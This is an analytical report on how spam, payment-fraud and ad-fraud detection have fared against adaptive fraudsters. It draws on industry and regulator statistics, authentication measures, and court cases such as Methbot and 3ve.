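Better classifiers reduce the need to wait for reports. In 2023 Google announced that Gmail was using RETVec, a text encoder, which is the part of a classifier that turns words into numbers. In the naive Bayes example, the filter ignored "pr1ze" until it had seen the misspelling in spam. RETVec works from the characters in a word, and Google trained it to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers, so a classifier can treat "pr1ze" much like "prize" the first time it appears. Google reported that RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and reduced the computing the model needed by 83%. The 38% presumably describes one classifier among several layers of defence, because a system that already catches 99.9% of spam can't catch 38% more. RETVec also came too late to explain the fall in spam sent, which had levelled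 off two years before.

Sender authentication checks where a message came from without examining its text. With one method, DKIM, the sending domain adds a digital signature that the receiving provider can check. DKIM dates from 2006, but according to Kaspersky, providers only began to give it much weight around 2012. Spammers responded by forging signatures, which they could do because many companies used short 512-bit keys. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft then switched to longer keys, and the forgeries stopped working. This is one of the few exchanges with spammers that defenders ended outright, because rewording a message doesn't help spammers get round a long key.

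A later standard, DMARC, checks that the authenticated domain matches the one in the sender's address shown to the recipient, and lets the domain's owner ask providers to reject mail that fails. According to *Kaspersky phishing attacks on PayPal down due to DMARC* (2015), phishing against PayPal fell by a third in a year, from 44% to 30%, probably because more providers had begun to use the standard. But those percentages seem to be PayPal's share of a larger group of attacks, so an increase in attacks on other companies would also have lowered PayPal's share.

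Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them. These senders must also include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing messages and keep their rate of spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google said that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail fell by 65% in 2024, but the share of email that Kaspersky classed as spam rose slightly that year and fell slightly in 2025. This is roughly what one would expect, because spammers can authenticate their own domains and so unwanted messages can still meet the requirement. Authentication does establish who sent a message, which lets the provider hold past complaints against the domain.

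Spammers have also found ways to send mail from domains with excellent reputations. In 2025 Kaspersky found them putting fraudulent text into Google Forms and entering victims' addresses, so that Google sent the notifications. They did much the same with Google Groups, replies to YouTube comments and invitations to join an organisation on OpenAI's platform. These messages pass every authentication check because they do come from Google or OpenAI.

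### Text messages, messaging apps and business fraud

By 2014 spammers were advertising mass mailings by text message, WhatsApp and Viber. That year, links in email accounted for only 6.4% of Kaspersky's detections of phishing links already in its databases. Kaspersky's later counts for messaging apps come from Android users who volunteer their data. On Telegram, Kaspersky says its software blocked an average of 45 attempts a day to follow phishing links in 2021, and 170 a day to follow phishing or scam links in 2023.

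This growth alone is weak evidence of displacement. Kaspersky may have had more volunteers in 2023, and fraudsters would have followed people onto messaging apps even if email had no filters. The emails are better evidence. Kaspersky (2026) lists emails that draw people into a messaging app or a phone call among the main trends of 2025. Some were calendar invitations that contained little more than a WhatsApp number. Such a message contains almost nothing a filter can use to identify it as fraud, and the fraud takes place where the mail provider can't see it.

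Text-message fraud also seems to be more profitable per victim than email fraud. The median loss in 2020 was $400 for fraud that began with an email, $800 for a text message and $1,170 for a phone call, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures reproduced in Comparitech's *Spam statistics*. Reported losses to text-message fraud reached $470 million in 2024, about five times the 2020 figure, according to the commission.

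Reported losses to business email compromise are still several times larger than those to fraud by text message. Kaspersky says attackers in 2025 invented an earlier conversation between two colleagues and forwarded it to a third with a request to pay a bill. In another fraud, the attacker pretends to represent a famous brand and asks a company for a refundable deposit to become the brand's supplier. Kaspersky first saw this fraud in 2025 and blocked over 80,000 such messages in December alone.

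The FBI put reported losses to business email compromise at about $250 million in 2015, $2.7 billion in 2022 and $2.8 billion in 2024. Losses grew about elevenfold while spam's share of email fell and Gmail's filter was already catching nearly everything it could recognise, though they have been fairly flat since 2022. Some of the increase may be due to more victims reporting the crime, and the figures don't show that the people who used to sell pills by spam are now forging invoices.

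The FBI's 2024 figure came from about 21,000 complaints, an average of roughly $130,000 each. If each fraud began with one email that a filter missed, those emails would be far too few to change any provider's published error rate.

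## Payment fraud: what official loss statistics show

Payments leave better records than email does, because each one has an amount and a date, and fraud victims usually want their money back. European banks have to report fraud to their regulators, and trade bodies elsewhere collect similar figures. In most data series, the fraud rate for card payments stayed level or fell over the past decade while spending grew. But fraudsters have increasingly persuaded people to send the money themselves, and losses from these scams have risen.

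### How a bank scores a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuer has a fraction of a second to approve the payment, decline it or ask for more proof. Its detector compares the payment with the card's usual amounts, places and pace of spending. It also factors in the merchant, since some sell goods that are easy to resell. For an online purchase, it may have data about the device. It also checks for links to other accounts, such as a delivery address that appears on a previously disputed payment.

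These signs can add up just as words do in the naive Bayes spam filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, so the starting log-odds are −8.11.

| Sign | Fraudulent payments with it | Genuine payments with it | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device new to this card | 40% | 2% | +3.00 |
| Merchant sells gift cards | 10% | 1% | +2.30 |
| Amount over five times the card's average | 24% | 3% | +2.08 |
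| Delivery address linked to a disputed payment | 5% | 0.1% | +3.91 |

A payment with the first three signs scores −0.73, which corresponds to a 32% chance of fraud, and the issuer might ask for a one-time code. The linked address raises the chance to 96%, which is high enough for the issuer to decline the payment.

Labels from customers' disputes arrive weeks late. The issuer also has few labels for the payments its current detector blocks, because it may never find out whether a declined payment was fraudulent. Spam filters have less of this problem. The issuer can get some of the missing labels by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments, but then somebody has to bear the losses from the fraudulent ones.

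The neural networks of the early 1990s, such as Falcon, used a list of measurements that analysts had designed by hand. Later detectors, many built from large sets of decision trees, used longer lists that included device data and links between accounts. The newest models process the sequence of payments itself, much as a language model processes text. They learn by predicting some details of payments from others, which requires no fraud labels. A smaller classifier trained on disputes then uses what they have learned.

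The payment processor Stripe announced a model of this kind in May 2025, trained on tens of billions of payments. Stripe said the model raised detection of card testing at large merchants from 59% to 97%. In card testing, fraudsters try many stolen card numbers with small purchases. Like Mellon Bank's results in 1993, this is an early figure from an interested party. It also covers a single kind of attack, which leaves a pattern across many payments.

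### Card-fraud rates since 2016

The most detailed long series is in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, compiles from its members' reports. The fraud rate and number of cases in the table come directly from UK Finance, and the other two columns are calculated from its totals.

| Year | Fraud rate (basis points) | Share of attempted fraud stopped | Cases (millions) | Average loss per case |
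|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.4 | 61% | 1.82 | £339 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 63% | 2.84 | £202 |
| 2021 | 6.3 | 65% | 2.82 | £186 |
| 2022 | 6.0 | 64% | 2.73 | £204 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 65% | 2.69 | £205 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 67% | 3.41 | £174 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | 69% | 3.78 | £158 |

(The table omits 2017 to 2019 because the published rates for those years don't fit the published losses. Together they would mean that card spending jumped 41% in 2018 and fell 23% in 2019. Some of the rates are probably listed under the wrong year.)

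Since 2022 the rate per pound spent has stayed between 5.7 and 6.0 basis points, which is a stable outcome by the earlier definition. But the number of cases rose 38% over the same years. Fraudsters now take smaller sums from more cards, so more people have to report a fraud and replace a card.

The same figures give a rough idea of why the rate fell after 2016. Dividing losses by the rate puts total card spending at about £736 billion in 2016 and £1,044 billion in 2025. Fraudsters tried to take 21.8p per £100 spent in 2016 and 18.5p in 2025, including the fraud that banks stopped. Banks failed to stop 38.5% of this attempted fraud in 2016 and 30.9% in 2025. So attempted fraud grew more slowly than spending, and banks stopped a greater share of it. The second effect was somewhat larger, but the split is approximate because a payment that a fraudster retries several times may be counted as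 stopped each time it is declined.

The main source for the European Economic Area (EEA) is the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), published jointly by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). World figures come from the Nilson Report, a trade newsletter. Its *Card fraud losses worldwide in 2023* put card fraud at 6.81 cents per $100 in 2022 and 6.58 cents in 2023. The 2024 figure appears in a Nilson press release carried by Mammoth Times, *Global card fraud losses at 33 billion* (2026). Australian data come from AusPayNet, a payments industry body, in its *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* and its figures for the two previous calendar years.

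| Cards issued in | Period | Fraud rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 6.8, 6.6, 6.4 |
| EEA | Six half-years, 2022 to 2024 | 2.6, 3.3, 3.3, 3.4, 3.4, 3.1 |
| Australia | 2023, 2024, year to June 2025 | 7.0, 7.9, 7.2 |
| United States (from Nilson's figures) | 2023, 2024 | 11.0, 10.2 |

Earlier ECB reports, which covered a slightly different area, put the European rate at 3.8 basis points in 2012, 3.6 in 2019 and 2.8 in 2021. The rate has mostly stayed between about 2.5 and 4 basis points for more than a decade.

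The United States is an exception. Its fraud loss rate is about twice that of the rest of the world, according to Nilson, and the Federal Reserve's surveys of larger debit-card issuers show that losses roughly doubled as a share of spending between 2011 and 2021, to more than 17 basis points. The Federal Reserve's figures for 2023 show that merchants and cardholders bear most of those losses, which may be partly why issuers let the rate rise.

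European averages also obscure differences between countries. FICO's *The Story in Basis Points* shows that over one year the rate fell from 1.85 to 1.79 basis points in Spain and rose from 2.41 to 3.91 in Norway. FICO sells fraud detectors and emphasises bad news. Its *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High* reports record European card fraud losses of €1,692 million for 2025, but total losses can rise while the rate stays flat if people spend more.

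Rounding can hide changes in a fraud rate. The EBA and ECB describe the rate across all payment types as stable at about 0.002%, but the total value of fraud rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion. The published rate for credit transfers was 0.001%, which could be anything from 0.0005% to 0.0015% before rounding, so the actual rate could almost triple without changing the published figure.

The trend in the fraud rate also depends on whether one counts euros or payments. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the value of instant transfers in much of the EU grew 74% and the value of fraud on them grew 59%, so the fraud rate by value fell by about 9%. The number of instant transfers grew 98% and the number of fraudulent ones grew 175%, so the fraud rate by number of payments rose by about 39%.

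### What chip cards changed

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip instead calculates a new code for each payment from a secret key that stays inside it, which makes a copied code useless for the next payment. Britain moved to chip cards with a PIN in the mid-2000s. Figures from APACS, then the British payments industry's association, show what happened to losses:

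| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards lost or stolen | £114.5m | £54.1m |
| Cards stolen in the post | £72.9m | £10.2m |
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m |
| Online, phone and mail-order purchases | £150.8m | £328.4m |

The PIN made stolen cards much less useful. Counterfeit fraud rose at first, because fraudsters could still use copies of British cards in countries whose shops and cash machines read only the stripe. It has since fallen almost to nothing as those countries adopted chips, and was £4.7 million in 2025. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card, where the chip gives no protection, more than doubled. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so displacement from other types of card fraud explains only part of that increase, but total card fraud was higher in 2008 than before chip and PIN.

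The United States went through the same change about ten years later. In October 2015 the card networks made merchants without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

Chips in payment cards have ended most counterfeiting, just as longer keys ended the forgery of email signatures. Both measures worked without a detector having to recognise fakes. But fraudsters moved online, and remote purchases still account for about 71% of British card-fraud losses.

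### What strong customer authentication changed

In 2020 the EU began requiring strong customer authentication, which means customers must prove their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a one-time code sent to their phone. Banks may skip the check for some payments, such as small contactless ones, and the rule doesn't apply to banks outside the EEA. Fraud rates can therefore be compared between payments with and without the check, and between payments within the EEA and those involving banks outside it.

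Inside the EEA, the EBA and ECB found twice as much fraud per euro on card payments without strong authentication as on those with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, the ratio was three to one. Fraud rates differed much more by geography, and were 17 times higher on card payments sent outside the EEA than on domestic ones. The ECB's summary of an earlier edition put the rate outside the EEA at ten times the domestic one, but because of revisions the two editions aren't directly comparable.

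The rule does not explain the whole 17-fold difference, because the EBA and ECB found substantially more fraud outside the EEA than inside it even on authenticated payments. If authentication accounts for the entire three-to-one ratio, a factor of nearly six is still due to other causes, such as poor cooperation between banks in different countries and shops that still read magnetic stripes.

The ratios of two and three are also imperfect measures of how well authentication works. Banks skip authentication mostly when they expect little fraud, which would make it look less effective than it is. But fraudsters look for exempt payments, which raises the fraud rate on those payments and makes authentication look more effective.

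The UK adopted the same requirement but enforced it later, so British figures allow a comparison over time. Losses on remote card purchases fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reports that UK Finance's members credited strong authentication for the fall. Over the same period, losses from criminals opening or taking over card accounts in someone else's name tripled, from £26.3 million to £79.1 million. By 2025 these losses had fallen to £54 million, but remote-purchase losses had risen to £423.5 million, more than before the rule.

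Remote-purchase fraud fell from about 5.0p per £100 of all card spending in 2021 to 3.8p in 2023, then rose to 4.1p in 2025, so most of the gain relative to spending has lasted. Fraudsters now trick customers into reading out their one-time codes, then use a code to make a single purchase or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance says the codes have still reduced the average loss per case.

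### How much of this is due to machine learning?

One exemption from strong authentication depends directly on a fraud detector. A bank with a low enough fraud rate may skip the check on remote payments of up to €500 that its risk analysis scores as safe. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate was 0.08% for card payments exempted this way and 0.12% for payments that merchants initiated under an earlier agreement, which also go without the check. The rate for all remote card payments in 2024 as a whole was 0.091%.

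The payments that detectors picked out as safe were only about as safe as the average remote payment, but they had no second check, and many of the others did. The detectors therefore seem to have chosen well enough to make up for dropping authentication, which also spared customers an extra step. The fraud rate on these payments also fell, from 0.11% in late 2022. This comparison is probably the closest the official statistics come to measuring detectors separately, though the payments differ in many other ways.

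Nilson attributes the recent decline in the world rate to AI, PINs, chips, tokenization (replacing the card number with a substitute) and encryption, without separating their effects. The large changes in particular types of fraud mostly followed new hardware or rules. Better detectors seem more likely to explain the slow rise in the share of fraud that British banks stop, from 61% to 69% in nine years, though authentication presumably contributed too. The pattern fits Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' argument that a defender who is doing badly at equilibrium has to change the game, because retraining won't be enough.

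Without retraining, fraud would probably have risen, as the experiment by Zeager et al. suggests, but no country has switched off its detectors to find out by how much.

### When the victim makes the payment

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending money by lying about who will receive it or what it is for. UK Finance has comparable figures from 2020, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026.

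| Period | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses | Share of authorised losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | £421m | 42% |
| 2021 | £730m | £583m | 44% |
| 2022 | £727m | £485m | 59% |
| 2023 | £709m | £460m | 62% |
| 2024 | £744m | £484m | 56% |
| 2025 | £703m | £576m | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | £344m | £316m | 65% |

Authorised fraud made up 35% of losses in 2020 and 48% in the first half of 2026, when it was 22% higher than a year earlier. A similar shift occurred in the EEA, where manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion, so fraud by manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly. In Ireland, fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million (The Irish Times, *Central Bank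 records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026).

This looks like displacement, although the totals can't show that the people who used to steal card numbers now run scams. The changes within authorised fraud are better evidence. In one group of scams, the victim means to pay somebody real, such as a solicitor, and the fraudster substitutes another account. British banks now check whether the name the customer types matches the account, and show warnings. This group's share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In the other group, the victim means to pay the fraudster, who is posing as a seller, an investment firm or a lover. The name matches the account, so the check doesn't flag the payment. Losses in this group rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and each of its four types set a record.

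Detectors of unusual behaviour have the same difficulty. If a customer has been persuaded to invest in a fake fund, the log-odds of fraud again start at −8.11. The customer's own phone, usual location and correct password are as common in these scams as in genuine payments, so they add nothing. If 90% of scam payments but only 10% of genuine ones go to a new payee, that adds 2.20. A larger amount than usual might add 1.10. The total is −4.81, or a 0.8% chance of fraud, so the bank would have to hold up about 120 genuine payments to stop one such scam. A detector trained mostly on stolen accounts would do worse, because it would count the customer's own phone as evidence that the payment is genuine.

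The fraudster can also make the payments less unusual. Investment scams often start with small sums, so a later, larger payment goes to a payee the customer has paid before. British romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average in 2025. Warnings do little when the victim trusts the fraudster more than the bank. Fraud labels also arrive late, since some victims of investment and romance scams take years to realise what happened. Part of the 2025 increase therefore comes from scams that began earlier.

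Revisions make the recent trend harder to interpret. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that UK Finance's first figures for 2024 showed a 20% fall in authorised cases, which UK Finance attributed to better detection and customer awareness. The 2026 edition of UK Finance's figures gives 232,427 cases for 2023 and 231,474 for 2024, a fall of about 0.4%.

### What reimbursement rules changed

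Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it split the cost equally. The receiving bank is the one that can spot an account opened to collect stolen money, but it previously had little financial reason to look. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and applies only to payments between UK accounts through the two main transfer systems.

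Banks refunded 88% of the losses covered by the rule in its first year, and 89% over the first 15 months, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*. But across all authorised fraud, victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025, slightly less than in 2023. Many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code, and the rule excludes payments abroad and larger companies. The rule made the most difference for purchase scams, in which goods never arrive. The share of those losses refunded rose from 62% to 78% in a year.

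If banks responded to the new costs by guarding the covered payments more closely, fraudsters should have moved to payments outside the scheme. The consumer organisation Which? points out that authorised fraud rose sharply on international transfers and on transfers within a single bank, which the mandatory scheme does not cover. These increases fit that prediction, but they could also reflect the 40% growth in investment scams in 2025, since fraudsters may send the proceeds abroad whatever the refund rules are. Total authorised losses have risen since the rule began, although the prospect of a refund also gives victims a reason to report scams they might otherwise have kept quiet about.

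Banks now want other companies to share the cost of fraud. UK Finance says 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online, though these accounted for only 32% of losses because many were small purchase scams. UK Finance has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is sound because a social network can remove a fake investment advertisement before anybody sees it, while a bank gets involved only when the customer wants to pay.

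### Evidence on AI-assisted fraud

UK Finance and the European authorities classify fraud by payment method and by the trick used, but don't record whether the fraudster used AI. Most of the evidence on AI use comes from companies that sell fraud detectors. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, say criminals use AI to write convincing impersonations and to insert fake video into identity checks. BioCatch, which analyses how people type and handle their devices, found that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose 62% in 2025, while confirmed cases of authorised payment fraud rose only 7%. Either banks stopped most of the extra attempts, or BioCatch's count includes many that would have failed anyway.

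British losses from card accounts opened with stolen or fake documents fell 17% in 2025, to £16.1 million. These losses ought to be among the first that AI increases, since opening an account often requires a document and a selfie, which AI can fake. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* credits the banks with catching fakes despite better AI.

Other records show fraud rising. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that companies filed over 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, more than in the first half of any previous year, and that identity fraud and account takeover drove the increase. Unauthorised payment fraud cases fell 17% in the same months. The database also includes frauds that never pass through a bank's payment system, such as a phone contract taken out in a stranger's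 name, so attackers may have moved to companies with weaker checks.

*The right side of AI*, a Mastercard report based on a vendor survey of 300 fraud executives, expects generative AI to increase losses, but this is evidence of industry opinion. Open banking lets customers pay from their bank account through another company's app. Firms that offer such payments were less alarmed, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026). They said fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, though this too is anecdotal.

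So far AI has had no visible effect on card-fraud rates. If AI is raising losses, it is most likely doing so in authorised fraud, where the attacker's main task is talking to the victim, and language models are good at conversation. The increase since 2024 is consistent with this, but authorised-fraud losses also rose 39% in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### Unreported fraud, prevention costs and declined payments

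Official loss figures leave out fraud that victims don't notice or report, though victim surveys can catch some of it. The Office for National Statistics, which surveys people in England and Wales, found that fraud rose 31% to about 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025, according to MoneyWeek's *Scammers steal over £600 million from Brits*. UK Finance counted 3.7 million cases in 2024, up 24%.

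The survey and UK Finance's figures both show cases rising. Their totals are similar partly by coincidence, since the survey includes attempts that cost the victim nothing, while UK Finance counts every defrauded card separately and includes businesses. The survey still suggests that the recent rise is real and not just a result of people reporting more.

A flat fraud rate can also be expensive to maintain, and the loss series don't include spending on prevention. *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026), from the trade publisher PYMNTS, finds that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their fraud losses keep rising.

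Official loss statistics also exclude genuine payments that a detector declined, which can far outnumber the frauds, as in the earlier false-positive calculation. People made about 111 billion payments with cards issued in the EEA in 2024, of which 17 million were fraudulent. If issuers had wrongly declined only one payment in 1,000, they would have blocked 111 million genuine payments, or six and a half for every successful fraud. At the average payment of €36, those declined payments would represent €4 billion in sales, three times the value of all card fraud that year.

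For the US in 2015, the consultancy Javelin estimated $118 billion in wrongly declined payments and $9 billion in card fraud, an even higher ratio. Most of that $118 billion was probably not lost, because a customer whose card is declined can try another card or pay later, and a merchant loses only the profit on a sale that never happens. In the European example, if one customer in ten gave up, the lost sales would be €400 million, compared with €1.3 billion of fraud.

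## Ad fraud: industry audits, court cases and disputed measurements

Unlike card fraud, ad fraud leaves no disputed charges to add up, so its figures are estimates, mostly from companies that sell detectors. In a series of audits between 2014 and 2019, estimated losses rose and then fell, but the auditors changed what they counted during that period.

### How fake views earn money

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, the publisher's software offers the space to an ad exchange. The exchange describes the page and the visitor to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers, and runs an auction in a fraction of a second. The winning ad loads, which counts as one impression, and the advertiser usually pays per thousand impressions. For search ads, the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Intermediaries take a share of the money before the rest reaches the publisher.

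Fraudsters can set up a website full of copied articles and send bots to view the ads. They can also sell visits to real publishers, who want a larger audience and may not know the visitors are bots. In domain spoofing, fraudsters offer ad space that they claim is on a well-known site, but the ad loads somewhere else.

A publisher profits from bot visits only if each visit costs less than its ads earn. If, to use invented prices, a visit costs 2 cents and each ad earns half a cent, a page with six ads makes 1 cent per visit, while one with two loses 1 cent. In 2014 the detection company White Ops, now HUMAN Security, audited ads bought by members of the US Association of National Advertisers (ANA). White Ops and the ANA reported in *The Bot Baseline* (2014) that the sites with the most bots averaged six ads per page, compared with two on popular sites.

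### How detectors separate people from programs

A verification company attaches code to an ad to collect data about the browser that loads it. An outdated browser is one warning sign. In the 2014 audit, 58% of impressions from Internet Explorer 6, which was 13 years old, came from bots. A network address belonging to a data centre is another, because few people browse the web from one. Unusual timing is a third. About half of the bots didn't follow normal waking hours, and in one campaign 95% of the bot fraud arrived in bursts on Saturdays at noon.

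Better bots avoid all of these signs. Two thirds of the bot traffic came from home internet addresses, because the operators had infected people's computers. Some bots used the owner's cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor, so they appeared to have a real person's browsing history. They moved the mouse over ads and put items in shopping carts. On sites with few bots, the bots stayed engaged with a page 5% longer than people did.

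Detection code can also test the browser with a small task that a bot is likely to get wrong. The verification company keeps changing the task so that the bot's author can't prepare for it. But many ad formats allow only a fixed one-pixel image, which records little more than the fact that something loaded. When White Ops examined over 50 billion impressions in 2018, fewer than half allowed the full test.

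### Four audits and three ways of counting

White Ops and ANA carried out four audits. Each time, White Ops put its code into the participants' ads for a few months, measured the share of impressions that went to bots, and estimated the worldwide loss. In 2014 it found that 11% of display ad impressions and 23% of video ad impressions went to bots. Those shares of worldwide spending, which was $40 billion on display ads and $8.3 billion on video ads, amount to an estimated loss of $6.3 billion.

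| Period of audit | Advertisers | Desktop display | Desktop video | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2014 | 36 | 11% | 23% | $6.3bn for 2015 |
| August–September 2015 | 49 | 11% | 23% | $7.2bn for 2016 |
| October 2016–January 2017 | 49 | 9% | 22% | $6.5bn for 2017 |
| August–September 2018 | 50 | 8% | 14% | $5.8bn for 2019 |

ANA and White Ops' *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016) found the bot rate basically unchanged and assumed that ad spending would grow by 15%, so the rise to $7.2 billion doesn't mean that fraudsters were getting better at evading detectors.

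The later fall is harder to interpret. ANA (2017) calculated that applying the participants' results to the whole market, as the first audit had done, would give a loss of $3.3 billion. It published $6.5 billion as its main estimate, reasoning that the participants had done better than other advertisers. For ANA and White Ops' *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019), White Ops again based its estimate on participants' data. The resulting estimate, $5.8 billion, is 11% lower than $6.5 billion but 76% higher than $3.3 billion. The two audits may also have covered different ad formats, so neither comparison is reliable.

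The 2018 audit also left out fraud that advertisers had not paid for. Attempted fraud amounted to 20% to 35% of all impressions, and White Ops estimated that losses would have been at least $14 billion without filters and refunds. By that estimate, defenders stopped nearly 60% of the attempted fraud by value. Without a comparable figure for 2014, it is unclear whether fraudsters attempted less fraud or defenders stopped more of it.

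Some of the improvement is probably real. White Ops found that bot traffic had become more expensive, and that sellers who once took credit cards on the open web had moved to invitation-only forums. Video fraud also fell sharply, from 22% to 14%. But nearly half of the 2018 participants were new, and 90% of all participants used verification services, so they were hardly typical advertisers. The head of Forensiq, a rival detection company, had already told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that he doubted the first audit's percentages represented the whole market. The Association of Canadian Advertisers' *Bot Fraud Pervasive Across Canadian Campaigns* (2017) used a different detector and reported a different level, with 6.5% of impressions invalid across seven advertisers.

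Results for individual advertisers are also hard to interpret. All 11 returning participants with a bot rate below 5% in 2014 had a higher rate in 2015, and all those above 10% had a lower one. Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, since an unusually low or high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. ANA and White Ops instead took the pattern as a reason for constant vigilance.

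### What happened when suppliers knew about the audit

White Ops announced that the first audit would run through August 2014, but secretly continued it in September. One advertiser's bot share fell from 41% on 2 August to 4% two days later, stayed low until the end of the month, and was back at 38% by 9 September. This is the clearest oscillation in the ad-fraud record, and the bot suppliers were apparently responding to the audit.

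In a separate case, a brand told its supplier that over 90% of the traffic was bots. The share fell to 4% because the supplier started sending that brand people who were paid to look at ads. The supplier had moved the bots to customers who hadn't complained, and those customers still got over 90% bots. A brand that measured only its own ads would have recorded a success.

Unlike the 2014 audit, the 2015 audit was not announced beforehand. If the announcement lowered the measured rate in 2014, the actual rate may have fallen by 2015 even though the measured rate did not change.

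Bot operators also planned for their bots to be caught. ANA and White Ops (2016) describe a "profit window" that opens when a computer is infected and closes once so many detectors recognise it that nobody will pay for its views. Operators sold traffic from newly infected computers at high prices and traffic from those infected earlier to less careful buyers. Profits held steady as long as operators infected new computers faster than defenders found the old ones. Defenders could therefore keep improving their lists of known bots without reducing fraud.

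### Methbot and 3ve

In December 2016, White Ops (2016) exposed Methbot, an operation run from Russia, and estimated that it was taking $3 million to $5 million a day from US advertisers and media companies. US prosecutors described how it worked in an indictment made public in November 2018. The operators rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres and leased over 650,000 network addresses, which they falsely registered to make the servers look like home computers. Their programs ran a fake browser, moved a fake mouse, paused videos halfway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. The operators claimed to be showing the ads on more than 5,000 real websites.

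White Ops found the bot in the ad traffic it was checking. It published the addresses and the forged site names so that other companies could block them. According to the indictment, the scheme ended that same month. In 2021 a US jury convicted the scheme's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Prosecutors said that businesses paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake views over about two years. At the rate White Ops estimated, Methbot would have taken that much in less than three days. Prosecutors count only what they can prove, and White Ops may have valued every fake view at the price of a real one on a premium site, but the difference is still very large for one of the best-documented cases of ad fraud.

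The operators of 3ve mostly used other people's computers. According to prosecutors, they infected over 1.7 million machines and loaded ads in hidden browsers, so the views came from real home internet addresses. They also hijacked blocks of network addresses. ANA and White Ops (2019) report that 3ve's bots prevented detection code from running properly. When this happens, the advertiser's server counts more impressions than the detector does. ANA and White Ops recommend treating a large and persistent gap as a sign of fraud, once the advertiser has ruled out a technical error.

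No single company could see enough of 3ve to shut it down, so advertising platforms, security companies and government agencies worked together. US authorities seized internet domains that the operators used to control the infected computers. Detectors had helped to find both operations, but ending 3ve required seizures and arrests. Prosecutors put the losses from 3ve at over $29 million.

### What public seller lists changed

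Domain spoofing worked because a buyer couldn't easily check whether a seller had the right to sell space on a given site. In 2017 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. If the file for a newspaper's site doesn't list the seller, the buyer can reject the offer without judging whether the visitor is human.

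By the 2018 audit, only 14% of domains had a valid ads.txt file, but they accounted for 78% of impressions. The rate of sophisticated bot fraud was 2.2 times higher on domains without a valid file. Part of that difference probably exists because careful publishers adopted ads.txt first. If the two rates are averages over impressions, about 62% of the fraud was still on domains that had the file. An ads.txt file can't stop bots from visiting a real site, or a fraudster from listing himself as the authorised seller for a site he owns.

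As with email authentication and chip cards, the defence blocked one kind of forgery, and some fraudsters switched to other methods. White Ops saw growth in apps disguised as other apps and in fake views on internet-connected televisions. It found only 3% bot fraud in mobile display ads, which it attributed to their low price and the small number on each page.

### Figures from 2024 to 2026

More recent figures come mainly from DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection. DoubleVerify (2025) reported that bot fraud peaked in the second half of 2024 and was 122% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Most of the increase came from video ads in mobile apps. The company separately counts general invalid traffic, which includes bots that identify themselves. General invalid traffic rose 86% in the second half of the year, and 16% of that traffic came from bots linked to AI tools, such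 as OpenAI's GPTBot. Even if there were no such bots a year earlier, they would account for only about a third of the increase.

According to DoubleVerify's 2026 figures, reported by the trade publication PPC Land, fraud in North America affected 0.9% of desktop ads, down 48% from the year before, and 0.8% of ads in mobile apps. These rates cover all sophisticated fraud, while the earlier report gives growth in bot fraud, so the two can't be combined to show a rise followed by a fall. DoubleVerify's clients also pay it to keep their ads away from bots. In tests of unprotected ads, it found that AI bots made 15% of the clicks, though not all of those bots were fraudulent.

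A fraud-detection vendor benefits from reporting a lot of fraud in the market and very little among its own clients. The published figures fit that pattern. They may still be accurate, but the pattern is a reason to look for independent tests.

### Adalytics' test with known bots

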